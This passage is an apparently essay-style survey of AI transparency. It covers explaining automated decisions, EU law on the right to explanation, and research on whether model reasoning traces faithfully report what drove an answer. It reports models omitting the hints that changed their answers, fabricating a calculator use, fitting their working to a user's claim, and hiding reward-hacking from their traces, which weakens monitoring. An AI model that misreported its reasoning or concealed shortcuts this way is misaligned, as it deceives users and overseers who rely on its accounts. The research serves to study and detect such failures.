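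Transparency fails if any one of the three is missing. Suppose the shopping assistant really does give repair records the most weight when it recommends dishwashers. If the retailer keeps a clear and accurate description of the ranking only in its engineers' files, the buyer learns nothing, because there is no disclosure. If the retailer links to 300 pages of technical specification, she has the information but can't use it, because it isn't clear.

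The note is inaccurate if it attributes the ranking to repair records when the ranking is based on commission. This is the most dangerous of the three failures because a reader cannot detect it from the note alone.

A note can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. If commission counts for twice as much as repair records, "we consider repair records" is true, but the retailer has not disclosed the factor that matters most. A note's accuracy therefore depends on what a reasonable reader will conclude from it as well as on each statement in it.

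Nobody can judge how clear a disclosure is without knowing who will read it. A table of weights may be clear to a statistician but useless to most buyers.

Questionnaires measure how transparent people think information is, which can differ from how transparent it is. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Research*, a notice about a later study of the same three parts, the researchers defined transparency as the perceived quality of information and found that it could predict how trustworthy people thought the source was. This definition is sensible for studying what people think of their managers, but a buyer deceived by a false note would rate it highly for disclosure, clarity and accuracy. Transparency in the sense of a true and understandable account is stricter, because the account has to be true whatever the buyer thinks of it.

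### Process and rationale

An organisation willing to disclose still has to choose what to describe. In *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) build on work by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge to distinguish between openness about a decision, about the process behind it, and about the reasons for it. They call openness about reasons "transparency in rationale".

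They illustrate this with a sketch from the British comedy *Little Britain*. An official types a claimant's details into her computer and announces, "Computer says no." The claimant learns only the decision. If she turned the screen round to show him an inscrutable algorithm, he would see the process too, but the scene would be even more absurd. He expects the bottom-line reasoning, which would allow him to accept the refusal rationally.

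A full account of the process would be very long. de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht divide a public body's use of AI into three phases. Officials first set the system's goals and decide how to weigh them when they conflict. Programmers then choose the data, train the system and decide how accurate it must be. Finally, officials use its results in decisions. Full transparency would mean publishing the deliberations from the first two phases, the training and test data, the source code and the records of how officials used the results.

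A rationale can be much shorter. In their example, an AI system helps a bank clerk judge a loan application. It explains that a loan of this size requires a certain amount of collateral, because a stated percentage of people with less have defaulted, and that this customer has too little. The customer learns the rule, the reason for it and the fact about her that triggered it. If she finds the decision unfair, she can tell the clerk why, and the clerk starts an appeal.

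They recommend that public bodies generally give the public the rationale for decisions but keep much of the process private. Code simple enough for the public to follow would probably be easier to game and might produce worse decisions. Officials who deliberate in front of an audience may avoid changing their minds or asking basic questions, and AI is complicated enough that they need to ask many. People who see the code may also suspect that it isn't the code actually in use.

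This argument concerns only perceived legitimacy, meaning whether the public finds decisions acceptable, and de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht admit that it rests on many assumptions and guesses. Even if it correctly identifies what makes people content with a refusal, it doesn't establish what they need to know about that refusal.

They also consider the objection that officials will invent attractive reasons after they have decided, and that only someone with access to the process could then tell whether those reasons were sincere. In reply, they cite research on lobbyists in the European Union, who have to present serious, well-reasoned arguments even behind closed doors. This suggests that private discussion need not be cruder than public justification, but it doesn't show that the published reason is the one that decided the case. The comparison is also weaker for software, because lobbyists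 argue seriously in private to persuade somebody, whereas a scoring program can produce a score without persuading anyone.

A better answer is their suggestion that auditors, researchers and others who can decipher algorithms may still have access to the process. The applicant would get the rationale, and someone with the necessary skills could check that it is the real reason for the decision.

An affected person needs both the criteria for a decision and the reasons for those criteria, much as Vredenburgh argued. "The program subtracts 15 points for a short credit history" describes a step without justifying it. "We lend only to people who are likely to repay" offers a justification, but one that would fit any refusal. Giving both is not enough unless the justification explains the step.

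### Five things a lender could disclose

An invented example makes it easier to compare kinds of disclosure. A lender's AI system gives every applicant 700 points and subtracts some for each of up to 50 features of their financial record. One applicant loses 40 points for a missed payment, 35 for using most of her credit-card limit and 15 for a short credit history:

700 − 40 − 35 − 15 = 610

The lender refuses anyone who scores below 640, so it refuses her. The table compares five things it could tell her.

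| Disclosure | What she can understand | What she can check | What she can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender used AI | That a program played a part | Nothing about her own case | The use of a program, but not its result |
| Every weight in the model | How the system treats applicants in general | Her score, if she also has her own data | Any rule that looks unfair, once she finds it |
| The three reasons | What counted against her | Whether each one is true of her | A mistake in her record, or the relevance of a factor |
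| The change that would reverse the refusal | How to qualify next time | Whether the lender accepts her after the change | Little, unless the change concerns a mistake |
| Who reviewed the result | Who is responsible | Whether anyone looked at her file | The result, but without knowing its grounds |

An applicant who learns only that the lender used AI still doesn't know how the system decided, because the lender could truthfully say the same thing whether the system scored applicants fairly or used criteria irrelevant to lending. The disclosure is still useful, because she can ask for a human to look at her case and find out whether she has any rights concerning automated decisions. It may also change how much she trusts the lender.

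The list of weights contains the most information. If she also had her own data and the cut-off, she could calculate the 610 herself and catch any arithmetic error. A journalist or regulator could use the list to discover rules that never affected her, such as a penalty for living in a poor district. But most of the 50 entries have nothing to do with her refusal, and she would have to find the three that do. She couldn't do that with a neural network that has millions of weights.

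The three reasons show her which facts mattered. Suppose she made the payment on time and her bank recorded it as missed. Correcting the record would raise her score to 650, enough for the loan, but she will only think to correct it if the lender mentions the missed payment. She also needs to know how many points she lost for each reason. If the lender had instead made a mistake about the length of her credit history, correcting it would raise her score only to 625, and the lender would still refuse her.

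A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result. If she reduces her card use enough to remove the 35-point penalty, her score rises to 645 and she qualifies. She can act on this, but she needs to know how far to reduce her card use, because she has to recover at least 30 of those points. The advice holds only while the lender keeps its cut-off at 640 and the rest of her record stays the same.

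More than one change would reverse this refusal, and the lender chooses which to mention. If it advises her to pay down her card, she might overlook the payment wrongly recorded as missed. She would also learn how to meet the lender's standard for card use, but not whether that standard is reasonable.

If she has only a reviewer's name, she can complain to someone but doesn't know what to dispute. The name is much more useful when she also has the three reasons, because she can then send proof of the payment to a person with the authority to change the result.

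None of the five, as described, includes the lender's reason for treating card use as a sign of risk. The lender could add the share of past borrowers with similar card use who failed to repay, as in de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht's example. The applicant could then ask whether those borrowers resembled her.

A short notice could give her score and the cut-off, the three deductions with a sentence on why each factor matters, the level of card use at which the penalty disappears, and the address of someone who can correct mistakes. If the notice was true, it would let her understand the refusal, check the facts and dispute them. An auditor would still need the full list of weights to verify the notice.

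### Why European law does not accept a formula as an explanation

The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered a real case much like this one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

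A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in the judgment only as CK. The credit company Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically, and the operator said the assessment showed that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It argued that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more.

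In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, nevertheless ruled that the company had told her enough, although it had provided nothing further. CK challenged this before another court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's list included:

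- the personal data that had gone into her score;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the exact ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify all this.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The company must make clear which of the person's data it used, however complicated its system is.

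According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, an explanation of an automated decision must enable the person affected to understand and challenge it. The judges derived this from the purpose of the right to an explanation. The GDPR allows people to give their point of view on such a decision and to contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

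The ruling covers all three parts of transparency. The judges compared translations of the word "meaningful" and found that some emphasised usefulness or relevance, while the English and German words could also refer to intelligibility. They decided these meanings complement each other, so the information has to be both useful and understandable. The words "actually applied" mean it must also be accurate.

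The judges added that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. In the invented loan case, the lender might therefore comply by explaining that lower card use would have brought the score to 645. This is a suggestion to a national court about one kind of profiling, and a company could still choose a counterfactual explanation that is convenient for it.

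The ruling is less satisfying on how CK could verify an explanation. The Vienna court had seen clear signs that the company gave her untrue information, which showed very good credit standing while the profiling behind the refusal showed the opposite. It feared that companies could give false explanations if nobody could check them. The judges held that the company must explain any difference between the result it gave her and the one it actually used. They also noted that another part of the same article lets her check her own data. But they did not give her a general right to everything she would need to recalculate the score.

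The formula and year of scores on the expert's list would help someone test an explanation, while the short account of the reasons that the judges wanted would help CK understand one. Few people can use a list like the expert's, but without one they need somebody else to check the short account for them.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Three of its articles concern transparency for different audiences. Article 50 covers people who interact with an AI system or see what it generates. Article 13 covers what the maker of a high-risk system must tell the organisations that use it. Article 86 covers people affected by a decision that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output.

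In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable because technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise high-risk systems.

| Article | Who receives the information | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | People dealing with an AI system or its output | From 2 August 2026, with a delay until 2 December 2026 for marking generated content if the system was already on the market |
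| 13 | Organisations that use a high-risk system | From 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for products that already fall under EU safety law |
| 86 | People affected by a decision | Formally from 2 August 2026, but it depends on rules that apply later |

Article 50 requires the least disclosure to the person affected. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that providers of chatbots and similar systems must tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. This corresponds to the lender's statement that it used AI. Article 50 does not give the dishwasher buyer a right to know how the assistant ranks machines.

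Article 86 of the EU AI Act, "Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making", comes much closer to what a refused applicant needs. Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the right exists only where the system is high-risk, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 86 therefore seems likely to have little practical effect before December 2027. Until then, someone refused a loan by a fully automated system has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

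Under the Omnibus, providers can also generally keep selling a high-risk system that doesn't meet the new rules, as long as it was lawfully on the market before those rules applied to it and its design doesn't change significantly. A lender could therefore keep using an older scoring system for years after 2027 without receiving the information that Article 13 would require for a new one.

Enforcement will depend on national authorities. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared in 2026, only a few countries, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had told the European Commission which authority would be their contact point.

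### Withholding information openly

Even a company that wants to be transparent will keep some things to itself. A retailer typically gives its AI shopping assistant written instructions that customers don't see. It might tell the assistant to be polite, not to discuss products that aren't on sale yet, and to watch for fraudulent refund claims. Whether the assistant can keep these instructions confidential and still be transparent depends on what they contain and how it responds to questions about them.

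Suppose the buyer asks whether the retailer has given the assistant any instructions. If it replies that it has some but can't share them, it is withholding information openly. She knows there is something she hasn't seen, so she can take the advice less seriously or ask a member of staff. If it replies that it has none, it is concealing the instructions, and she has no way of knowing that she should do either. Reading out the line about politeness as though it were the only instruction would also be concealment, even though every word would be true.

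An assistant that openly declines to discuss its instructions is being honest, but that doesn't guarantee transparency. The instructions about politeness, future products and refunds don't affect which dishwasher comes first, so the retailer can keep them private and still explain the recommendation truthfully and clearly. But if the assistant openly refuses to discuss an instruction to put the retailer's own brand first, the buyer doesn't know why it recommended that machine, even though nobody has lied to her.

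The retailer could solve this with a note saying that the assistant shows the store's own brand first. The retailer can keep the wording of its instructions confidential and still be transparent, as long as it discloses how they affect the decision.

An assistant also has to be consistent about when it declines to discuss its instructions. If it refuses only when they are embarrassing, customers will soon learn that a refusal means the instructions are embarrassing, and the retailer will be tempted to have the assistant deny that they exist. The temptation is smaller if the assistant always declines to quote its instructions but always discloses anything in them that affects a recommendation.

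The difficult cases are those where the secret affected the decision and there is a good reason to keep it. If a lender told a refused applicant exactly which patterns its fraud check looks for, it would also be telling fraudsters what to avoid. The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a similar conflict in CK's case, because Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The court ruled that a country can't decide the matter in advance. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see, though the person should always be told something.

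The lender could apply the same idea by telling the applicant that a fraud check contributed to the refusal and letting an independent authority examine the details. She could ask for a review but couldn't check the evidence herself. The decision would be less transparent to her than the loan refusal with its three stated reasons, and the lender should admit that.

Someone shopping for a dishwasher has less protection. The right in CK's case covers automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so no court is likely to examine the assistant's instructions for her. If the assistant refuses openly, she at least knows that she is missing something.

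## Whether the account given is what happened

An AI shopping assistant can answer every question about its recommendation and still be wrong about how it reached it. A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by producing text that is likely to follow what came before. If a buyer asks why one dishwasher came first, a paragraph about repair records is a likely reply whether or not repair records affected the ranking, because the model has learned from human writing that people justify choosing a dishwasher this way.

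A faithful explanation reports the factors that actually produced the output. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) use Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness as the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can be convincing, and even give good reasons, without meeting this standard. The recommended dishwasher may well have the best repair record in the shop, but an explanation that credits the repair record is unfaithful if the system ranked that machine first because of the commission.

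### How a model added 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a clear example because most readers know the usual method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a more readable copy of part of the model out of "features", units that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features activated which others, then suppressed some of them in the original model to see whether its output changed as they expected from the tracing.

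When researchers gave the model 36 + 59, it used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other worked out the last digit from a memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model's explanation was that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The researchers traced the computation in this longer exchange and found the same two routes as before.

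Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. Training adjusted its internal workings until it got sums right. It learned to explain sums separately, by imitating training text in which people described their own methods, so its explanations did not need to match how it adds.

This is one example from a model released in 2024, and the researchers chose it because their method worked on it. They got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So the example shows that an account can be fluent, sensible and false, but not how often that happens.

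### People misreport their reasons too

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described something similar in people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

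Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused a judgement, so they give a cause that seems plausible, much as a bystander would. A shopper who praises the knit of the stockings and a model that describes carrying the 1 are both giving the standard explanation for that kind of result. People, as well as machines, can therefore misreport how they reached a result.

The comparison still doesn't make the assistant's explanation more useful to the buyer. An assistant may give the same mistaken account to a million customers, while a shopper's mistake about her stockings affects one purchase. But researchers can test a model far more thoroughly than a shopper. They can ask it a question, then change one detail and ask again without the model remembering the first attempt. Nisbett and Wilson could show only that position swayed shoppers as a group.

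### Lying, misreporting and leaving out the deciding factor

Suppose the ranking was based on commission and the assistant doesn't disclose this in its explanation. The explanation could be a lie, an honest mistake or an omission, and each bears differently on the assistant's integrity.

A lie always counts against integrity because the mismatch between words and conduct is deliberate, but it is hard to establish what a program believes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) approached this indirectly. The researchers took questions where a human had confirmed an illogical step in a model's reasoning, then asked the same model in a separate conversation to look for such steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found one for each of its 13 questions. The paper takes such results to suggest that the strongest models know when they are making logical errors.

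That conclusion is too strong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions it checked, so it flagged questions readily. And a student who finds a mistake in yesterday's homework may not have noticed it while writing. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts earlier cases that give somewhat more reason for suspicion, in which models wrote that they saw no hint in a question while using the hint to answer it. But even a denial may be a sincere error, as it was for the shoppers.

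A sincere misreport, such as the account of carrying the 1, involves no bad faith. It still counts against the system's integrity because the system's words don't match its conduct, but it counts against the people in charge only if they knowingly let it stand. The same is true of the retailer's mistaken note about repair records.

Some cases fall between lying and misreporting. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't compute. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and apparently guessed. The researchers call this bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that the speaker doesn't care whether the statement is true. In another version, the user said he had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which produces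 4. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's working changed to fit, so the working was not a check on whether the user was right.

No explanation can include everything, so an omission isn't always a fault. Leaving out the colour of the dishwasher is harmless if colour played no part in the decision. An omission counts against integrity when the missing factor decided the matter and a reasonable reader would assume the explanation included the deciding factor. Researchers can measure this failure more easily than the other two, because they can plant a factor themselves and check whether it appears in the explanation. They don't need to know what the model believes or everything that happened inside it.

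### The hint test

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace, which researchers usually call a "chain of thought", looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. The hint test checks whether it is one.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) contains an everyday version of the test. The questions come from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers chose posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. With one of these posts, the test runs as follows:

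1. Give the model the post and ask whether its author is in the wrong. Record the answer.
2. Ask again with one sentence added, according to which an expert thinks the author is not in the wrong.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to the one the expert favours.
4. Check whether the trace from the second attempt acknowledges the expert's opinion.

After many questions, the result is a simple fraction:

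faithfulness rate = traces that acknowledge the hint ÷ cases in which the hint changed the answer

The model fails if it changes its verdict because of the expert but presents the new verdict as the result of its own analysis of the quarrel. Following the expert is not itself a failure, since deferring to experts is often sensible.

Turpin and colleagues ran influential early tests of this kind in 2023. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they showed models worked examples in which the correct answer always came first, and the models then tended to choose the first option on new questions. The models' written reasoning didn't mention the position, just as the shoppers' reasons hadn't.

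Those models had no special training in long reasoning, which might have made their traces more reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models that did have this training. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so length does not indicate that a trace is complete.

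### Newer results, and what the rates depend on

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, most of them newer than the two in Chen's study. He used 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. A written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful than smaller ones.

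These figures come from another language model, which judged whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. Young also made a second count. He searched the traces for telltale phrases, accepted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three models. The two counts differ considerably.

| Hint that pointed to the wrong answer | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by phrases and then the panel |
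|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Labels attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the most instructive row, nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but the judge thought only about half relied on him. A reader of the others would learn that the professor had an opinion, but not that it had settled the question. This resembles the retailer's note that it "considers" repair records when commission counts for twice as much. Such a trace is faithful only if a mention is enough, and a mention is not enough for someone who wants to contest a decision.

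The wording of the hints matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the gap partly to his more explicit hints, and partly to possible changes in the model and a looser standard for what counted as acknowledging a hint. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and standard were used.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026) tested 15 models with cues about which answer someone would prefer. The cues either stated the preference outright or implied it, and they appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as the output of a search the model had run. All 15 models mentioned explicit cues more often than implied ones. In 12 of them, the trace was more likely to mention a preference the user implied than one a tool result stated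 outright.

The dishwasher buyer's own wishes reach the assistant in her message, where traces are most likely to mention them. A retailer's preference for certain brands could easily reach the assistant with the results of a product search. If the same pattern holds there, the trace is more likely to leave out the influence she most needs to know about.

A critic could object that ordinary questions contain nothing like planted hints, so *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked for unfaithful traces without planting any hints. In one example, a user asked for a fictional timeline in which President Wilson was not neutral. The model made him neutral anyway, apparently because the real Wilson was. In 27 of 30 traces, the model planned the geopolitics without mentioning how to portray him. In the other three, it stated his neutrality as a fact without mentioning that the user had asked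 for the opposite. The paper offers this as an illustration and leaves a systematic count to later work, so nobody can yet compare how often this happens with the rates from hint tests.

Most of these measurements come from open-weight models, whose traces outsiders can read in full. For GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest commercial models, the evidence comes mainly from its developer, OpenAI. Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that the company's tests had found the model's traces substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models.

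### How much a silent trace is worth

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a trace unfaithful merely because it omits a hint. Any explanation in words compresses a computation across millions of numbers, so it has to leave things out. They consider many of the traces that omit hints to be incomplete rather than false, and offer three kinds of evidence.

They first replaced traces with three dots. If the model's answer changed, the trace must have contributed to the original answer. In many settings, more than 20% of the traces that had failed the hint test passed this one, and in one setting 60% did. They also found that traces that never mentioned the hint could still carry part of its influence. In the forum example, the expert's opinion might lead the model to focus on the author's excuses, and the excuses might then lead to the verdict. The trace would describe real steps but leave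 out why the model took them.

Finally, they asked models the same question many times. When the hint came from a professor, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 traces. They took this to suggest that the model can report the hint but often leaves it out for brevity. When hints were hidden in labels or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference, which suggests a more persistent failure.

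The 90% sounds more reassuring than it is. If a model mentions a hint in only one trace out of ten, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentions it is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81.

A buyer or a loan applicant sees one explanation, not 16. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove a trace false. Their distinction matters to researchers who want to know how a model works, but it helps the applicant much less. If an explanation leaves out the reason her loan was refused, she can't contest that reason, whether the omission came from compression or from something worse.

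Another defence, which Young attributes to Baker and colleagues, is that a trace can help people monitor a model without mirroring its computation, so long as it tends to reveal the behaviour they are worried about. Some evidence supports this. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so its traces were a poor record of how it decided but a reasonably good way to detect harmful hints.

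How well a trace reveals the influence of commission depends on how often it mentions commission when commission was decisive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that commission decides one recommendation in five, and that traces never mention it when it played no part. A trace that mentions commission then shows that it played a part. If traces mention commission in 70% of the cases where it was decisive, a buyer who reads a trace that doesn't mention it can lower her estimate that commission decided the recommendation from 20% to 7%. If they mention it in only 25% of those cases, she can lower her estimate only to about 16%, so she gains little from reading the trace.

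The rate of disclosure can also be lowest where the stakes are highest. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned a reward. According to Young, the models learned to exploit the flaw but mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of their traces. Baker's argument is sound for models whose traces reveal misconduct, but someone has to keep testing whether they do.

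### Training a model to report on itself

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession" of any instructions it had broken or shortcuts it had taken. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a shortcut did not reduce the score for the answer. The model often confessed to faults that its answer had concealed, and the training made its confessions modestly more honest.

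A confession can include only what the model can report. If commission affects a ranking in a way that the model can't put into words, rewarding the model for honesty won't make it disclose that effect. Researchers have therefore tried to find out how much models can report about their own decisions.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes what it considers the most carefully controlled positive result. Researchers trained models to choose between options using randomly assigned weights. A model choosing between dishwashers, for example, might learn to give noise three times as much weight as price. In a separate conversation, the researchers then asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The model couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because they were random, or work them out from its earlier choices, because the conversation was new.

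The reports correlated with the real weights at about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. After the models were trained on examples of accurate self-report, the correlation rose to about 0.75 in subject areas that this training had not covered. The training also improved reports about the models' existing preferences by a similar amount.

The models may still have been reciting a stored fact about their preferences. An employee who has memorised the staff handbook can describe company policy accurately without noticing how she makes any particular decision. Reciting would matter to a buyer if the retailer later changed the ranking, because the description might stay the same.

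Other evidence on whether models have real access to their own states is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) concludes that accurate reports are often not enough to establish introspection, and that researchers also need evidence from inside the model.

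Researchers can test a model's account of its internal state by inserting a known concept into that state and asking the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used this method and found that models can report the concept correctly, but do so inconsistently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) identified internal components that influence whether a model reports such an insertion and where it says the insertion occurred. Some self-reports therefore depend on the state they describe.

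In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how much of a concept a model can report. They looked for internal patterns that make the model ready to use a particular word. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and found the pattern for soccer before the model had named it. When they replaced this pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

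They then divided the model's internal representation of a concept into the part made up of these patterns and everything else. The reportable part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. Replacing it with the same part of another concept's representation brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this with how people can describe a plan about where to go shopping but not the brain circuits that adjust their posture.

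The 6–7% figure describes how the model represents single concepts, not how much of a decision it can explain. The researchers also acknowledge that their technique is approximate and works best for concepts that are a single word. In one test, they gave the model a passage set in the past and asked it to predict the next word. Its prediction fit the tense, so it was using that information, but "past" did not appear among the words it was ready to report. When they asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. A factor can therefore shape an output but become reportable only when somebody asks about it.

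Asking a model about its internal state can also change that state, as *Don't Ask* (2026) found in models that rate their own states on a numerical scale. The paper recommends against using a self-report as a measurement unless someone has shown that it tracks the state from before the question. By this standard, an assistant's answer to "why did you pick that one?" needs testing before it is treated as evidence of how the assistant chose.

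Gurnee and colleagues also found that training what a model says can change how it acts. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, but didn't train its conduct in the tasks themselves. Its conduct in uninterrupted tasks improved anyway. Concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" became active inside the model during those tasks, and removing them undid most of the improvement. If integrity means words that match conduct, training the words is one way to bring the two closer. The result doesn't establish that the model's explanations became more faithful, and it comes from a company testing its own models.

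### What a user can know from a summary, or from nothing

Companies may show users the whole reasoning trace, a summary of it or only the final answer. Hiding the trace removes information, whatever effect a visible trace has on users' trust. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which the 12 models he studied had followed a misleading hint, and searched the trace and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

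| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the trace and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the trace | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read both the reasoning traces and the answers would have found a sign of the hint in about 88% of cases, and someone who read only the answers in about 33%. The models differed widely. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint in none of 819 answers, though a mention appeared in 93% of its traces.

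Young's method probably overstates how much the traces disclose, because his search words include "source" and "evaluation", which could appear in a long trace for unrelated reasons. The answers may also seem to conceal more than they do, because the prompt asked the models only to select an option, not to justify it. But if an answer does include reasons, and the trace shows that a leaked answer key determined the answer, leaving out the key counts against integrity.

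Summarizing a trace adds another step at which the deciding factor can be lost. If 70% of traces mention that factor and the summaries preserve 80% of those mentions, the user sees it in 56% of cases. When it is missing, she can't tell whether the trace never included it or the summary dropped it. A company that shows summaries could measure how often they drop it by comparing them with the full traces, but its customers can't make that comparison.

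If the company hides the trace altogether, the user has only the answer and any explanation she asks for afterwards. That explanation is a new text, with all the weaknesses of the account of carrying the 1. The company may have a legitimate reason for hiding the trace. If customers read the raw traces, the company will be tempted to train the model to write presentable ones, which could reveal less to its own safety staff. But if the traces are hidden, the user depends on the company, or on an auditor it allows in, to read them for her.

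She can still run a crude hint test. She could ask for a dishwasher in two separate conversations, mentioning in only one that her brother likes a certain brand, and repeat this a few times because answers vary by chance. If the brand consistently ranks higher when she mentions her brother, his opinion is affecting the recommendation, whatever reasons the assistant gives. She can't test the commission this way because she can't change it. The retailer, or an auditor with access to the system, can swap the commissions on two dishwashers and see whether they switch places in the ranking.

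## What experiments show about transparency and trust

Few people will test an AI system's explanation by changing the system's inputs, such as by swapping the commissions on two dishwashers. Most will read the explanation and decide how much to believe. Researchers study that decision by showing different groups different explanations for the same answers, then measuring how much people say they trust the system, how often they follow it, or how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

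### The Delft calorie experiment

The experiment that bears most directly on integrity is the one Mehrotra and colleagues ran at Delft University of Technology. They asked 160 people to estimate the calories in photographs of dishes from around the world, with help from an AI assistant. Each person played 15 rounds, and a round went as follows:

1. The person looked at a photograph, rated their own confidence and picked one of four calorie counts.
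2. The assistant picked one of the same four, listed the ingredients it had identified and explained its choice. The person ticked a box if they believed the assistant could estimate the calories better than they could.
3. The person chose whether to go with their own answer or the assistant's.
4. The person rated how comfortable they felt about the choice and how helpful the explanation was.
5. The person saw the correct answer and could adjust a trust meter, which ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50.

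Participants gained ten points for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, and the top three scorers qualified for a €15 voucher. The assistant was right in 11 of the 15 rounds, and its four mistakes came in the same rounds for every participant.

The researchers randomly assigned 40 people to each of four kinds of explanation. The baseline version named the source of the nutrition data, gave a calorie total and stated the assistant's choice. The other versions added more, and each began by declaring a principle, such as "I think it is important to be honest". For one plate of curry, they went on like this:

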